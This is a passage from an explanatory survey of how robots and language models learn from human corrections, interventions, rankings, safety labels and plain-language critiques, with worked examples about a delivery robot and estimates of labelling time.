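Mehta and Losey first tested the method with simulated people, who gave six responses to teach the arm to carry coffee close to a table or avoid passing over a laptop. A mix of corrections, demonstrations and rankings worked best, and corrections worked best alone. They attribute the success of corrections to the robot updating after each one, whereas it received the demonstrations all at once. The advantage of corrections may therefore come as much from their timing as from their content.

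Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. On the task of reaching a goal while keeping away from the user, the unified method came closer to the ideal path than all three rivals. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for two of the rivals. However, participants didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback.

Two of the rival methods also let people correct part of a movement. But after two demonstrations the robot still made such large errors that participants kept demonstrating the whole task. A correction saves work only if most of what the robot does is worth keeping, which is a reason to start with demonstrations and then move to corrections.

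The robot also needs a way to represent what the labeller is protecting. In further simulations, an older method had a feature for distance to the goal but none for the laptop, so it treated every correction as information about the goal. The unified method did better here because it could learn the missing feature. When the robot already had all the relevant features, the older methods did as well or better.

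### Fifteen minutes with a delivery robot

An intervention, in which a person takes control while the agent is acting, combines a veto with a correction. Peng and colleagues used interventions to train a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, without a hand-written reward. One task was to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front. The other was to follow a person at a set distance.

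The robot chose an action every 0.2 seconds, and a supervisor either allowed it or took over. During a takeover, the method gives the person's action a target value of +1 and the robot's action −1. An uninterrupted action gets a slightly discounted version of the value of the best action available in the next situation. The robot also learns to imitate the person directly. At the lobby door, this would produce one good label, one true warning and no false warnings.

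Training took no more than 15 minutes, and the supervisor had to watch throughout. Anyone who walked in front of the robot also spent time on the training.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person's action is the best one, which is less plausible for machines that are hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) found that people's interventions on humanoid robots are often hesitant, inefficient or even wrong, and that a robot that copies them can learn the same faults. ROVE therefore learns which behaviour is valuable from experience of mixed quality, and uses that to train the robot.

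A correction may also be reliable in one respect and arbitrary in another. For example, labellers might all lift an arm to the same height over a vase but vary in how far they swing it to the side. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a robot's action and how consistent such corrections would be in each direction of movement. It uses these predictions as evidence of a constraint rather than copying the whole movement. With the same amount of data, it scored 91.2% on average across its test tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

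The absence of an intervention can be informative too. Bıyık describes a method called MILE, which assumes that people step in when they expect their own action to be better than the robot's by enough to justify the effort. In simplified form,

P(intervention) = Φ(value of person's action − value of robot's action − c)

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If c is 1, a person intervenes 16% of the time when the two actions are equally good, 50% when the robot's is worse by 1, and 98% when it is worse by 3. Silence is therefore much better evidence against a large harm than against a small one. As with vetoes, it is no evidence at all if the person isn't watching.

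### Takeovers on the road

Drivers who supervise self-driving systems correct them during ordinary use, but they often react late or take over unnecessarily. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 11,162 takeovers in Chinese cities. The cars recorded the 30 seconds before and after each takeover.

Imitating these recordings teaches a car to wait until the driver would have stepped in. Ren and colleagues therefore made copies of each driver's manoeuvre, shifted earlier in half-second steps. Some of the shifted manoeuvres left the road, and some takeovers had been unnecessary, so the researchers also added variations on the car's own plans. A trained scorer picked the best candidate, which replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score was clearly higher.

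| Training method | Success in reconstructed traffic scenes |
|---|---|
| None (the deployed model) | 70.87% |
| Imitating the recordings | 75.30% |
| Adjusting the paths before the takeover | 81.60% |

With the same takeovers, direct imitation removed about 15% of the failures, while the adjusted paths removed about 37%. Most of that improvement came from deciding when the correction should have begun and whether the car needed one.

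Even a well-timed takeover may be unrelated to harm. Only 22.3% of the raw takeovers in this dataset mainly concerned obstacle avoidance, compared with 35.8% for navigation. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier study of everyday driving in which drivers made most takeovers voluntarily, to adjust the driving to their wishes, and evidence that a classifier can separate these from takeovers the system required. Without such a filter, a penalty function would treat driving too slowly for someone's taste as a hazard.

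People can correct an agent earlier if they know what it is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students saw the agent's predicted path on a screen and intervened when it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. They first had to practise until they completed ten successful runs in a row, which adds to the human time required.

### Editing a bad answer

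A person can correct a language model by editing a bad answer. The developer can then train the model to reproduce the edited answer, or to prefer it to the original. If the editor replaces only the 100 harmful characters in a 1,600-character answer, about 94% of the edited answer is unchanged, so training the model to reproduce it mostly trains on text that didn't need correcting.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had one group of people write feedback on chatbot answers and another group edit the answers accordingly, which produced training examples from 14,461 answers. A model trained to imitate the editors returned the original answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy because copying got most of the words right. They then trained it to prefer good edits to both unchanged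 answers and poor edits, and the copying stopped.

Wang and colleagues found that some editors also took shortcuts, ignoring the feedback and changing what they thought needed changing, probably because large faults take more work to fix. These poor edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, whereas good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33. Deleting text is easier than writing it and may be enough to fix a dangerous instruction, but it doesn't help when the answer lacks a warning.

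The worst answers are also the least likely to be edited. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, as well as answers that most people rated "not helpful", since those would need complete rewriting. *Beemo* (2024), another collection of expert edits, recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer and let editors skip those that needed major improvement. Such data can teach a model to fix a flawed answer, but it contains few examples of answers the model should not give at all. To correct those, the labeller has to write a new answer, which is closer to a demonstration.

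Wang and colleagues don't report the time per edit. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four experts as they made 800 edits to answers about accounting. Larger changes took longer, and the correlation between editing time and size of change was 0.81 when the measure of size allowed for text copied from the reference material. The average time per edit therefore depends heavily on how bad the original answers are.

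*Correction as Annotation* (2026) measured how long the annotator took to correct a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin as the program improved. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the ninth. However, time per corrected word rose from about 29 to 42 seconds over the first three rounds, presumably because the annotator still had to check the words that were right. By the last round it was probably back below 30 seconds, perhaps because of practice.

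### The time between corrections

As with vetoes, the labeller also spends time waiting for the agent to make a mistake. If watching one run takes w seconds, a share p of runs contains a harm, and correcting it takes c seconds, then

human time per correction = w / p + c

Suppose a delivery takes 60 seconds to watch, a veto takes 1 second and a correction takes 20.

| Harm rate | Watching per harm | Total with a veto | Total with a correction |
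|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 s | 121 s | 140 s |
| 10% | 600 s | 601 s | 620 s |
| 1% | 6,000 s | 6,001 s | 6,020 s |

At a harm rate of 1%, counting only the 20 seconds of correcting would understate the labeller's time about 300-fold, because it leaves out the time spent watching. With that time included, correcting takes only 0.3% longer than vetoing, so a labeller who is already watching might as well show the robot what to do.

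In *Learning from Human Driving*, the agent already handled most straight roads well, so people had to intervene only at turns and intersections. The researchers made more training examples from the few corrections they had by flipping and rotating the camera images. Developers can also collect takeovers from customers who have to watch the road anyway. They don't have to pay these drivers to watch, but watching still takes the drivers' time and effort. Ren and colleagues used recordings that total about 186 hours at a minute each, and the drivers also had to stay attentive between recordings.

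A labeller can demonstrate a task without waiting for the robot to make a mistake. If 1% of deliveries cause harm, a labeller could demonstrate the delivery a hundred times in the 100 minutes it takes to see one harm. People can work even faster by doing the task with their own hands in front of a camera while the robot looks for similar movements in its existing recordings. Bıyık reports that such demonstrations take about a fifth as long as steering the robot remotely. Demonstrations teach a safe route quickly, but even a hundred may not include the situation in which the robot would break the vase.

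## Rankings

A labeller who can recognise which of two runs is better can rank them, even without being able to steer the robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such rankings to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which would be hard for a person to demonstrate. Much of the later work on rankings builds on this method.

### From choices to scores

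The reward model gives each run a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the formula for human choices with only two options, and with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Training then looks for scores that make the labeller's actual choices probable, by minimising the loss

loss = −ln P(chosen run beats rejected run)

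averaged over all the answers.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the lobby route a score of 2 and the corridor a score of 1, and the labeller picks the corridor. The model had assigned that choice a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Training raises the corridor's score and lowers the lobby's, both in proportion to the 73% probability assigned to the lobby. With a step size of 1, the corridor rises to 1.73 and the lobby falls to 1.27. The probability of the labeller's choice is now 61%, and the loss is 0.49. If the corridor had already scored 3 points higher than the lobby, the loss would have been 0.05 and the scores would hardly have changed.

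Christiano and colleagues showed pairs of one- to two-second clips to people, who took three to five seconds on average to choose between them. They used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Teaching a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make slips even when the choice is obvious. When someone slips on a pair that the model scores 5 points apart, this allowance lowers the loss from 5.0 to 2.9, so the slip does less damage. This is useful for teaching avoidance, since the choice between a broken vase and an intact one should be obvious.

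The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. In tests with simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Better doesn't mean acceptable

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, point out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant. No score separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. A robot may have learned perfectly to rank the back route above the corridor and the corridor above the lobby. If only the lobby is open, the robot will still go through it, unless someone has also compared that route with staying in the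 mailroom.

The order is still useful. A robot that learned from rankings would scuff the wall when the back door was locked, whereas the one that learned from strict approvals broke the vase.

Rankings cause problems when a developer turns each one into two labels, marking the chosen action "acceptable" and the other "unacceptable". Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, the developer pairs actions at random, and the labeller always picks the safer action when one is safer.

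| Actions in the pair | Number in 10,000 pairs | Is the "unacceptable" label true? |
|---|---|---|
| Two safe | 9,801 | No |
| One safe, one harmful | 198 | Yes |
| Two harmful | 1 | Yes, but the "acceptable" label is false |

Only 199 of the 10,000 "unacceptable" labels, about 2%, are correct. If a fraction p of all actions is harmful, the share of correct labels is 1 − (1 − p)². That share is 75% when half of all actions are harmful, 19% when 10% are, and 0.2% when 0.1% are.

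If labellers dislike waiting, a penalty function learned from rankings would treat the slowest harmless route much like the one that breaks the vase. An average safe action loses about half its comparisons, and a harmful one loses nearly all of them. But the 60-metre back route is so slow that it would also lose nearly all its comparisons with other safe routes.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids these false verdicts because it treats the chosen action only as better than the other. But 98% of the comparisons are about something other than harm, and it is hard to infer from the rest how much worse the harm is. If labellers always prefer a 25-metre route to a 26-metre one and an intact vase to a broken one, both comparisons come out 100% to 0%. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the better item always wins, a wider gap between the scores always lowers the loss. The size of the learned gap then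 depends on the limits the developer sets on the model. One remedy is to ask labellers how much better the preferred run is, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) calls a scaled comparison.

An even simpler remedy is to let the labeller answer "no difference in harm". At a harm rate of 1%, a forced choice provides only about 0.02 bit of information about which action is harmful, because in 98% of pairs the labeller has to choose on other grounds. With the extra option, the answer provides 0.16 bit, which is eight times as much and nearly as much as two separate yes-or-no labels. These figures assume that labellers never miss a harm.

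When clinicians choose between two chatbot answers, they often prefer one they consider no safer than the other. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,162 comparisons in which a clinician picked the better answer and also rated how harmless each one was, from −2 to +2. The clinicians rated the chosen answer safer in 54% of cases, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%.

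The paper's title suggests a worse result than these figures show. When the two ratings differed, the clinician had picked the safer answer 93% of the time, although giving both judgements together may have made them more consistent. The larger problem is that 42% of the choices were between equally safe answers. A reward model will fit those choices to some other feature, likely length, since the preferred answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

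### Adding a safety label

The most direct fix is to ask labellers whether each item is acceptable as well as which is better. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) did this for a language model. Labellers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

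Ranking responses by how fully they follow the request can give a different order from ranking them by safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request more fully, but a refusal is safer. A labeller who can give only one overall ranking has to decide which matters more, and two labellers may decide differently.

Dai and colleagues used a test to select 70 labellers from about 200 candidates. Each prompt had three to six answers, which gave 3 to 15 pairs. Labellers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall ranking. These rates are modest, since two people picking at random would agree half the time, but asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately helped.

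This method takes more work than a single ranking. For four answers to one prompt, a single ranking involves six pairwise choices, while this method involves twelve, plus four safety labels.

#### How the label sets a zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Each safety label acts as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, which scores 0, so harmful answers should score above 0 and safe answers below it.

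Suppose the cost model gives the delivery robot's corridor route a cost of −1, but the labeller has marked it harmful because of the scuffed wall. A cost of −1 means the model gave the corridor only a 27% chance of being more harmful than the borderline, so this label adds 1.31 to the loss, and training pushes the corridor's cost up past zero. The harmlessness ranking keeps the lobby's cost above the corridor's. The robot can then learn that both routes are unacceptable and that the lobby is worse.

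The language model trains on its helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score, where λ sets how heavily harm counts. The training program raises λ when the average harm score is above a set limit and lowers it when the average is below, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on test prompts, many designed to provoke harm. Dai and colleagues also trained a model on single overall rankings of the first round's answers, and its harmlessness improved much less. Using a safety classifier alone to score harm also worked much less well, which suggests that the labels and the rankings each helped.

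These results come from a model that started with a harm rate of 53%, at which about half of all random pairs of answers contain one safe and one harmful answer. When the rate is 2.45%, fewer than 5% of pairs do. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real shares may be lower. From the second round on, the researchers wrote new prompts to provoke harmful answers, since most of the old ones no longer did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method removes common harms, but not that it would find a harm that appears once in ten thousand answers.

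The limit on average cost is also weaker than a ban, because individual answers can exceed it. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost below zero, but switched to limiting the average because the stricter rule is hard to guarantee in training.

### Later versions of the repair

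Dai and colleagues' method has had several successors. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger dataset, with 265,000 labelled answers to 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference judgements. Twenty-eight people worked on it with help from AI. They also graded the harm in answers as minor, moderate or severe, which provides some of the information about strength that rankings lack.

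Ji and colleagues compared training on separate rankings with training on a single overall ranking. After training on separate rankings, the two newer of their three models beat their original versions on harmlessness 93–94% of the time, compared with about 87–89% after training on a single ranking. The oldest model showed almost no difference. The two methods also used different training algorithms, so the separate rankings may not account for the whole improvement.

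*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Dai and colleagues' method. It notes that the original gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its safety limit. The new method is designed to meet that limit with high confidence, but any such guarantee can only be as good as the cost model, which still depends on labellers having seen the harm.

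Elhassan and colleagues let safety override preference when ranking chatbots. If a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reversed the vote. Judging by how often votes and ratings conflicted, this would reverse at most about 6% of votes, but it changed the order of the chatbots. The method does not affect choices between equally safe answers.

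Another option is to rank responses by criteria in a fixed order, with safety first. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for answers to legal questions. If the documents supplied don't contain the answer, a response that declines to answer ranks above one that attempts it. If they do, the ranking depends, in order, on whether each response attempts an answer, whether the documents support it, whether it is correct and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides their ranking, so completeness can't make up for a lack of support.

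Discarding ties left only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Two responses that both try to answer an unanswerable question are tied, so the pair is dropped even though both responses are unacceptable. Labeling each response separately would have kept that information.

### Ranking several items at once

A labeller who has watched five runs can put all five in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats this as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best run, then the best of those left, and so on. For three runs, the probability of the order A, B, C is

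P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, this is 67% × 73%, or about 49%. With two runs, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

A ranking of three, four or five items implies 3, 6 or 10 pairwise choices. The information grows more slowly, to at most 2.6, 4.6 or 6.9 bits, because some of the choices follow from others. For example, if someone prefers the back route to the corridor and the corridor to the lobby, it follows that they prefer the back route to the lobby.

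In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) say that people may find it hard to give a full ranking when the differences are subtle, which is one reason pairs remain popular. They had an AI model rank three, four or five images of a robot's progress. In each of three simulated tasks, at least one group size roughly matched or beat the pairwise methods. But choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours the longer rankings, and because an AI model did the ranking, the experiment doesn't show how well people would do it.

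Developers often keep only the best and worst items from a ranked group, or the best and one other. Pukdee and colleagues find that a larger group makes the difference between best and worst clearer, but items of middling quality then rarely appear in the data. For example, a run in which a robot scuffs a wall might never be the best or worst of twenty, so the robot would learn little about how scuffing a wall compares with walking farther. Pukdee and colleagues recommend larger groups when labels are scarce, and smaller ones when labels are easy to get and producing the items is the main constraint.

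Ranking larger groups doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. If 1% of actions are harmful, a random group of five contains a harmful action only 4.9% of the time. If the developer labeled the lowest-ranked action in each group "unacceptable", more than 95% of those labels would be false.

The labeller can fix this by drawing a line in the ranking below the last acceptable item, much as in Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' word-sorting experiment. For the delivery robot, this one extra mark would give every run in the group an absolute label of acceptable or unacceptable. If all the runs were harmless, the labeller would put the line at the bottom.

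### Several criteria from one viewing

Watching two runs often takes longer than judging them, so it makes sense to ask more than one question about each pair. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people watched two videos of a robot side by side and picked the better one on several named criteria, such as speed, smoothness and damage. When the task was to put toast on a plate, one run might use the gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. It is hard to say which run is better overall, and hard to interpret the answer, but it is easy to say which is more hygienic and which handles the toast better.

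Torne and colleagues train one reward model for all the criteria. It takes the video and the name of a criterion and outputs a score for that criterion. The robot then learns which actions go with which combinations of scores, and the user asks for high scores on the criteria that matter.

For the toast task, labellers compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers on 41 differently worded criteria, or about five per pair. This was about 1.85 times faster per label than asking for one overall preference per pair, which implies that each pair took about 2.7 times as long (5 / 1.85) but produced five times as many labels.

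The labels were also more useful. In four tasks with a real robot arm, the method succeeded 75% of the time on average. Training on overall preferences averaged 34% with about as many labels, except in one task where matching the number would have been too expensive. One of the four tasks tested whether a user could direct the robot to a particular bowl, which suits a method with separate criteria. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 39%. Each method had only 20 attempts per task.

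These are success rates, and damage was only one of the criteria, so they don't show how much human time it takes to prevent a harm. Judging damage separately also doesn't make it more common. If 1% of runs cause damage, labellers will find no difference in damage in about 98% of random pairs. Torne and colleagues drop ties from training, so these pairs would teach nothing about damage, though they wouldn't create false warnings. A labeller who has just watched both videos could also say whether either run caused damage, which would identify the pairs in which both did.

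In the toast task, the labellers named the criteria themselves, so a developer who had thought only about speed and neat plating would learn that people also cared about hygiene and whether the robot destroyed the toast.

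## Critiques in plain language

When a labeller picks the better of two runs, the learning algorithm must infer why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education. A standard reward model treats every difference it can represent as an equally plausible reason, including that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A critique removes much of this guesswork because the labeller names the difference that mattered.

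A system that learns from critiques in plain language has to interpret sentences, which is harder than recording clicks. Some earlier systems reduced each sentence to a number. A survey, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), describes a 2021 project by Sumers and others that sorted comments into kinds, including verdicts on what the agent did and instructions about what to do instead. One of the project's methods estimated the reward from the sentiment of the comment. That method would extract little from "too close to the glass", which contains neither praise nor insult. Language models have made it practical to use the content of a comment as well as its sentiment.

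### One comment, three routes

Suppose the lobby has a glass vase on one side and a glass door on the other. The delivery robot passes 20 cm from the vase, and the labeller types "too close to the glass". The developer can turn this comment into training data, a change in the reward, or part of the program that controls the robot.

| Route | What the system makes of the comment | A possible misreading |
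|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the output | A new path 50 cm from the vase, which the robot learns to prefer to the old one | The new path keeps away from the door, and so runs closer to the vase |
| Changing the reward | A penalty for passing close to fragile things | A penalty for passing close to anything made of glass, which covers windows but not porcelain |
| Policy logic | "If passing the vase, keep a large distance" | "If in the lobby, keep a large distance", which leaves no way through a narrow lobby |

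The comment doesn't specify which glass the labeller meant, how far away is far enough, or what else needs the same care. Every method of learning from it has to fill these gaps, usually with a language model's guess about what people tend to want.

### Rewriting the output

In the simplest version, the labeller only has to point out a fault in a language model's output, and the model uses that comment to revise the output. The developer then trains the model to imitate the new version or to prefer it to the old one. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* describes an early form from 2022, in which Scheurer and others had the model write several new responses using the feedback. Later work, called imitation learning from language feedback, trained the model on its own revised answers.

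*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* breaks revision into small steps. Four labellers read pairs of long chatbot answers about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The chatbot then rewrote one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, so an answer with three disliked passages became a chain of four versions. Each two consecutive versions formed a training pair, with the later one treated as better.

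The researchers trained the chatbot on different sets of pairs and had people judge the resulting models' answers. Each model's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, reflects how often people preferred its answers.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original chatbot) | 0 | 1383 |
| The two answers, as ranked by the labeller | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
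| Original answer and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| A sample of the single steps | 277 | 1620 |
| All the single steps | 1,303 | 1634 |

The critique-trained model scored 169 Elo points higher than the model trained on plain rankings. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer the critique-trained model's answer about 73% of the time. The evaluation was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%.

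Marking passages added only 36 seconds to the roughly seven minutes that a plain ranking took. In those 36 seconds, labellers marked about ten passages and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which is faster than anyone could from scratch. They had presumably noticed most of the faults already while deciding which answer was better.

The marking also yields far more training pairs per hour than ranking, but the researchers warn against just counting pairs, because some kinds may be more useful for training than others. Their results support the warning, since most of the improvement came from better pairs. Using all 1,303 steps instead of a sample of 277 raised the score by only 14 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also credit the extra 9% of labelling time with a rise from 1612 to 1634, but both scores depend on the marked passages. The rise over plain ranking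 is from 1465 to 1634.

These scores measure how well the chatbot answered demanding questions about documents, and the study didn't measure harm. The chatbot was also small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters.

Like a ranking, a revised output shows what is better but not what is acceptable. If the robot is carrying a parcel that sticks out by 35 cm, and the model moves its path from 20 cm to 30 cm from the vase, both paths break the vase. The revision may also be worse than the original. If the model takes "the glass" to mean the door, it moves the path towards the vase, and the robot learns that this is an improvement. In the chatbot study, an automatic check tested whether each revision step had changed a single passage, which wouldn't catch this kind of mistake. A labeller who looked at the new path would catch it, but that takes more of their time.

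Training on nearly identical versions can also go wrong. Direct preference optimization is a widely used method that trains a model on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. When the researchers applied it to the single steps, the chatbot sometimes broke down. They got better results with a variant suited to pairs with small differences.

### Changing what the reward measures

A comment can also change the list of things the reward takes into account. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's distance from a laptop. A language model edits the list of features in three steps, which would work like this for the comment about the glass:

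- **Add.** If no existing feature explains the comment, the model proposes one, such as distance from the vase, and writes code to measure it.
- **Generalize.** The model guesses the broader aim, such as protecting fragile things, and widens the feature to match.
- **Mask.** The model removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a rug.

Demonstrations then set the weights. The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds, scoring the worst possible route 0 and the best 1. When all three steps were needed, the method scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features and 0.78 for a language model that rewrote the whole list at once.

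Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm. Depending on the task, the arm had to keep a bowling ball away from a wineglass and a ceramic plate, coffee away from electronics, or a lit candle away from paper. Participants rated the method significantly better than the add-only one at avoiding unintended consequences. Of the critique studies described here, this one comes closest to the problem of the vase, though it measured rewards and ratings, not actual breakages. The participants also had an easier job than the owner of a vase would, because the researchers had fixed the preference in advance and showed them the ideal path, so they only had to describe the difference.

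The second step determines how broadly the robot applies one comment. If the model chooses "fragile things", the robot will also protect a porcelain bowl that nobody has mentioned. If the model chooses "things made of glass", the robot will keep well away from windows and may knock over the bowl. The researchers say the model's common sense easily handles widely shared preferences but fails on personal or surprising ones.

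Their method also uses comments only to learn what matters. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", it ignores "even further" and learns the distance from demonstrations. "Too close" is also about distance, so the labeller would have to demonstrate a route as well, and that time should be counted as part of the time the critique takes.

#### Comments as directions

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, train a neural network to turn each run into a point in an abstract space and each comment into a direction. "Move farther from the stove" becomes a direction that leads from runs near the stove to runs farther away. When a person comments on a run, the system adds the two together:

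imagined better run = run shown + comment

The reward model then learns to score the imagined run above the real one, using the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. It also learns from the comments the person could have made but didn't. Someone who asks for more distance when they could have asked for more speed probably cares more about distance, so the run imagined from their comment should also score above one that is only faster. Each comment therefore gives the reward model several comparisons. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every form of feedback.

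In two simulated settings, the direction of a comment matched the actual difference between two runs 83% to 85% of the time, so about one comment in six pointed the wrong way. The researchers also had to collect 321 runs and about 500 sentences for a single toy kitchen before any user gave a comment. The system is limited to the kinds of object in that data, so a network trained in that kitchen could not account for a vase. Hirota and colleagues leave vague comments to future work. For example, "Be careful around that stove" could mean that the robot should slow down, keep its distance or lift its arm.

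#### Comments as comparisons

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn comments into comparisons. The system looks for the best settings for something that is expensive to test. One example is the thickness of the parts of a car body, where each test gives several measurements, including the car's weight and the force on the passenger in a crash. The user answers questions about the test results in ordinary language. The language model reads all the answers so far and labels which result the user would probably prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A statistical model learns from these labels and picks the next settings to test. Labelling pairs worked better than having the language model give each result a numerical score.

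The statistical model allows for some wrong labels, which helps with scattered mistakes, but a misread comment could make many labels wrong in the same way. If a language model misread "the glass" as the door, it would label the path farther from the door as better in every pair, and the labels would look consistent.

### Turning the comment into policy logic

A system can also turn comments directly into a robot's control program, without going through a reward. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, built such a system for people with paralysis. The user watches a robot fetch things in a kitchen and says or types what they think. For each phase of the task, a language model uses a framework from occupational therapy to relate the comments to the user's physical and psychological needs, and infers the user's preferences. For example, it might infer that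 the robot should normally keep a medium distance, but a large one when it approaches the user's side, because the user is uncomfortable there. The model then turns these preferences into decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to choose a setting such as "high".

The notes were necessary because, in pilot tests, translating comments directly into decision trees led to severe logical errors. Someone who says "that scared me, it's too fast!" may want the robot to move more slowly all the time, slow down only when it comes near, or just announce itself first.

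The system produces ten sets of trees, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest structural faults. If every set has a fault, it flags them for human review. The second model checks only the form of the trees, such as whether every branch ends in a valid setting, so a tree that kept the robot away from the glass door but did not account for the vase would pass.

Two experts compared the 42 notes from the study with the finished trees and found that the trees represented all 42 correctly. Any misreading is therefore more likely to happen when the model interprets the comment than when it writes the tree. Three occupational therapists judged that the trees reflected what the users had said and posed no practical risk, but nobody ran the trees on a robot.

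A decision tree takes effect without any training, and people can read it. The vase's owner could spot the word "door" in a tree much more easily than its equivalent in a neural network's millions of numbers. But a misreading of the critique also takes effect immediately, and the robot will repeat the mistake on every trip until someone notices.

### Time per comment

None of the studies that timed critiques counted harms. Shankar and colleagues asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis about comfort and safety around a robot, but measured the burden on the user. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways, in varying order.

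| Method | Answers completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | All | 4 min 10 s |
| Spoken or typed comments | All | 6 min 16 s |
| Comparisons | 41 of 153 | Stopped at 30 min |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours, or 18 times as long as the comments. That ratio overstates the advantage of comments, because a well-designed system wouldn't ask about every pair. The 41 completed comparisons were close to the minimum that the researchers' preference model needed, and they took about five times as long as the comments.

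The questionnaire was the quickest of the three methods. Participants answered direct questions about the robot's settings in seven situations, which is efficient when the developer already knows what can go wrong. They could not have used a form with no question about vases to say that the vase mattered, but they could raise any concern in a comment. Their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. Shankar and colleagues didn't compare the robot behaviour that the three methods would produce, so it is unclear whether a robot would learn more from six minutes of comments than from four minutes of questions.

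Hirota and colleagues timed how long it took to comment on or compare runs of a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Ten people each gave 20 comments and 20 comparisons. Comments took 11.3% less time each than comparisons, even including the typing, because participants watched one run per comment and two per comparison. The robot's best run was also rated higher during training when it learned from comments. However, eight participants found comparisons convenient, while only six found comments convenient.

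The saving depends on how long each run takes to watch. If watching takes w seconds, choosing takes j and commenting takes c, a comment needs w + c seconds and a comparison needs 2w + j. Commenting is therefore quicker when

c < w + j

If a delivery takes 60 seconds to watch and choosing between two takes 5, a labeller can spend up to 65 seconds writing a comment on one delivery before the critique takes longer than a comparison. Christiano and colleagues used very short clips, so a whole comparison took about as long as typing a few words.

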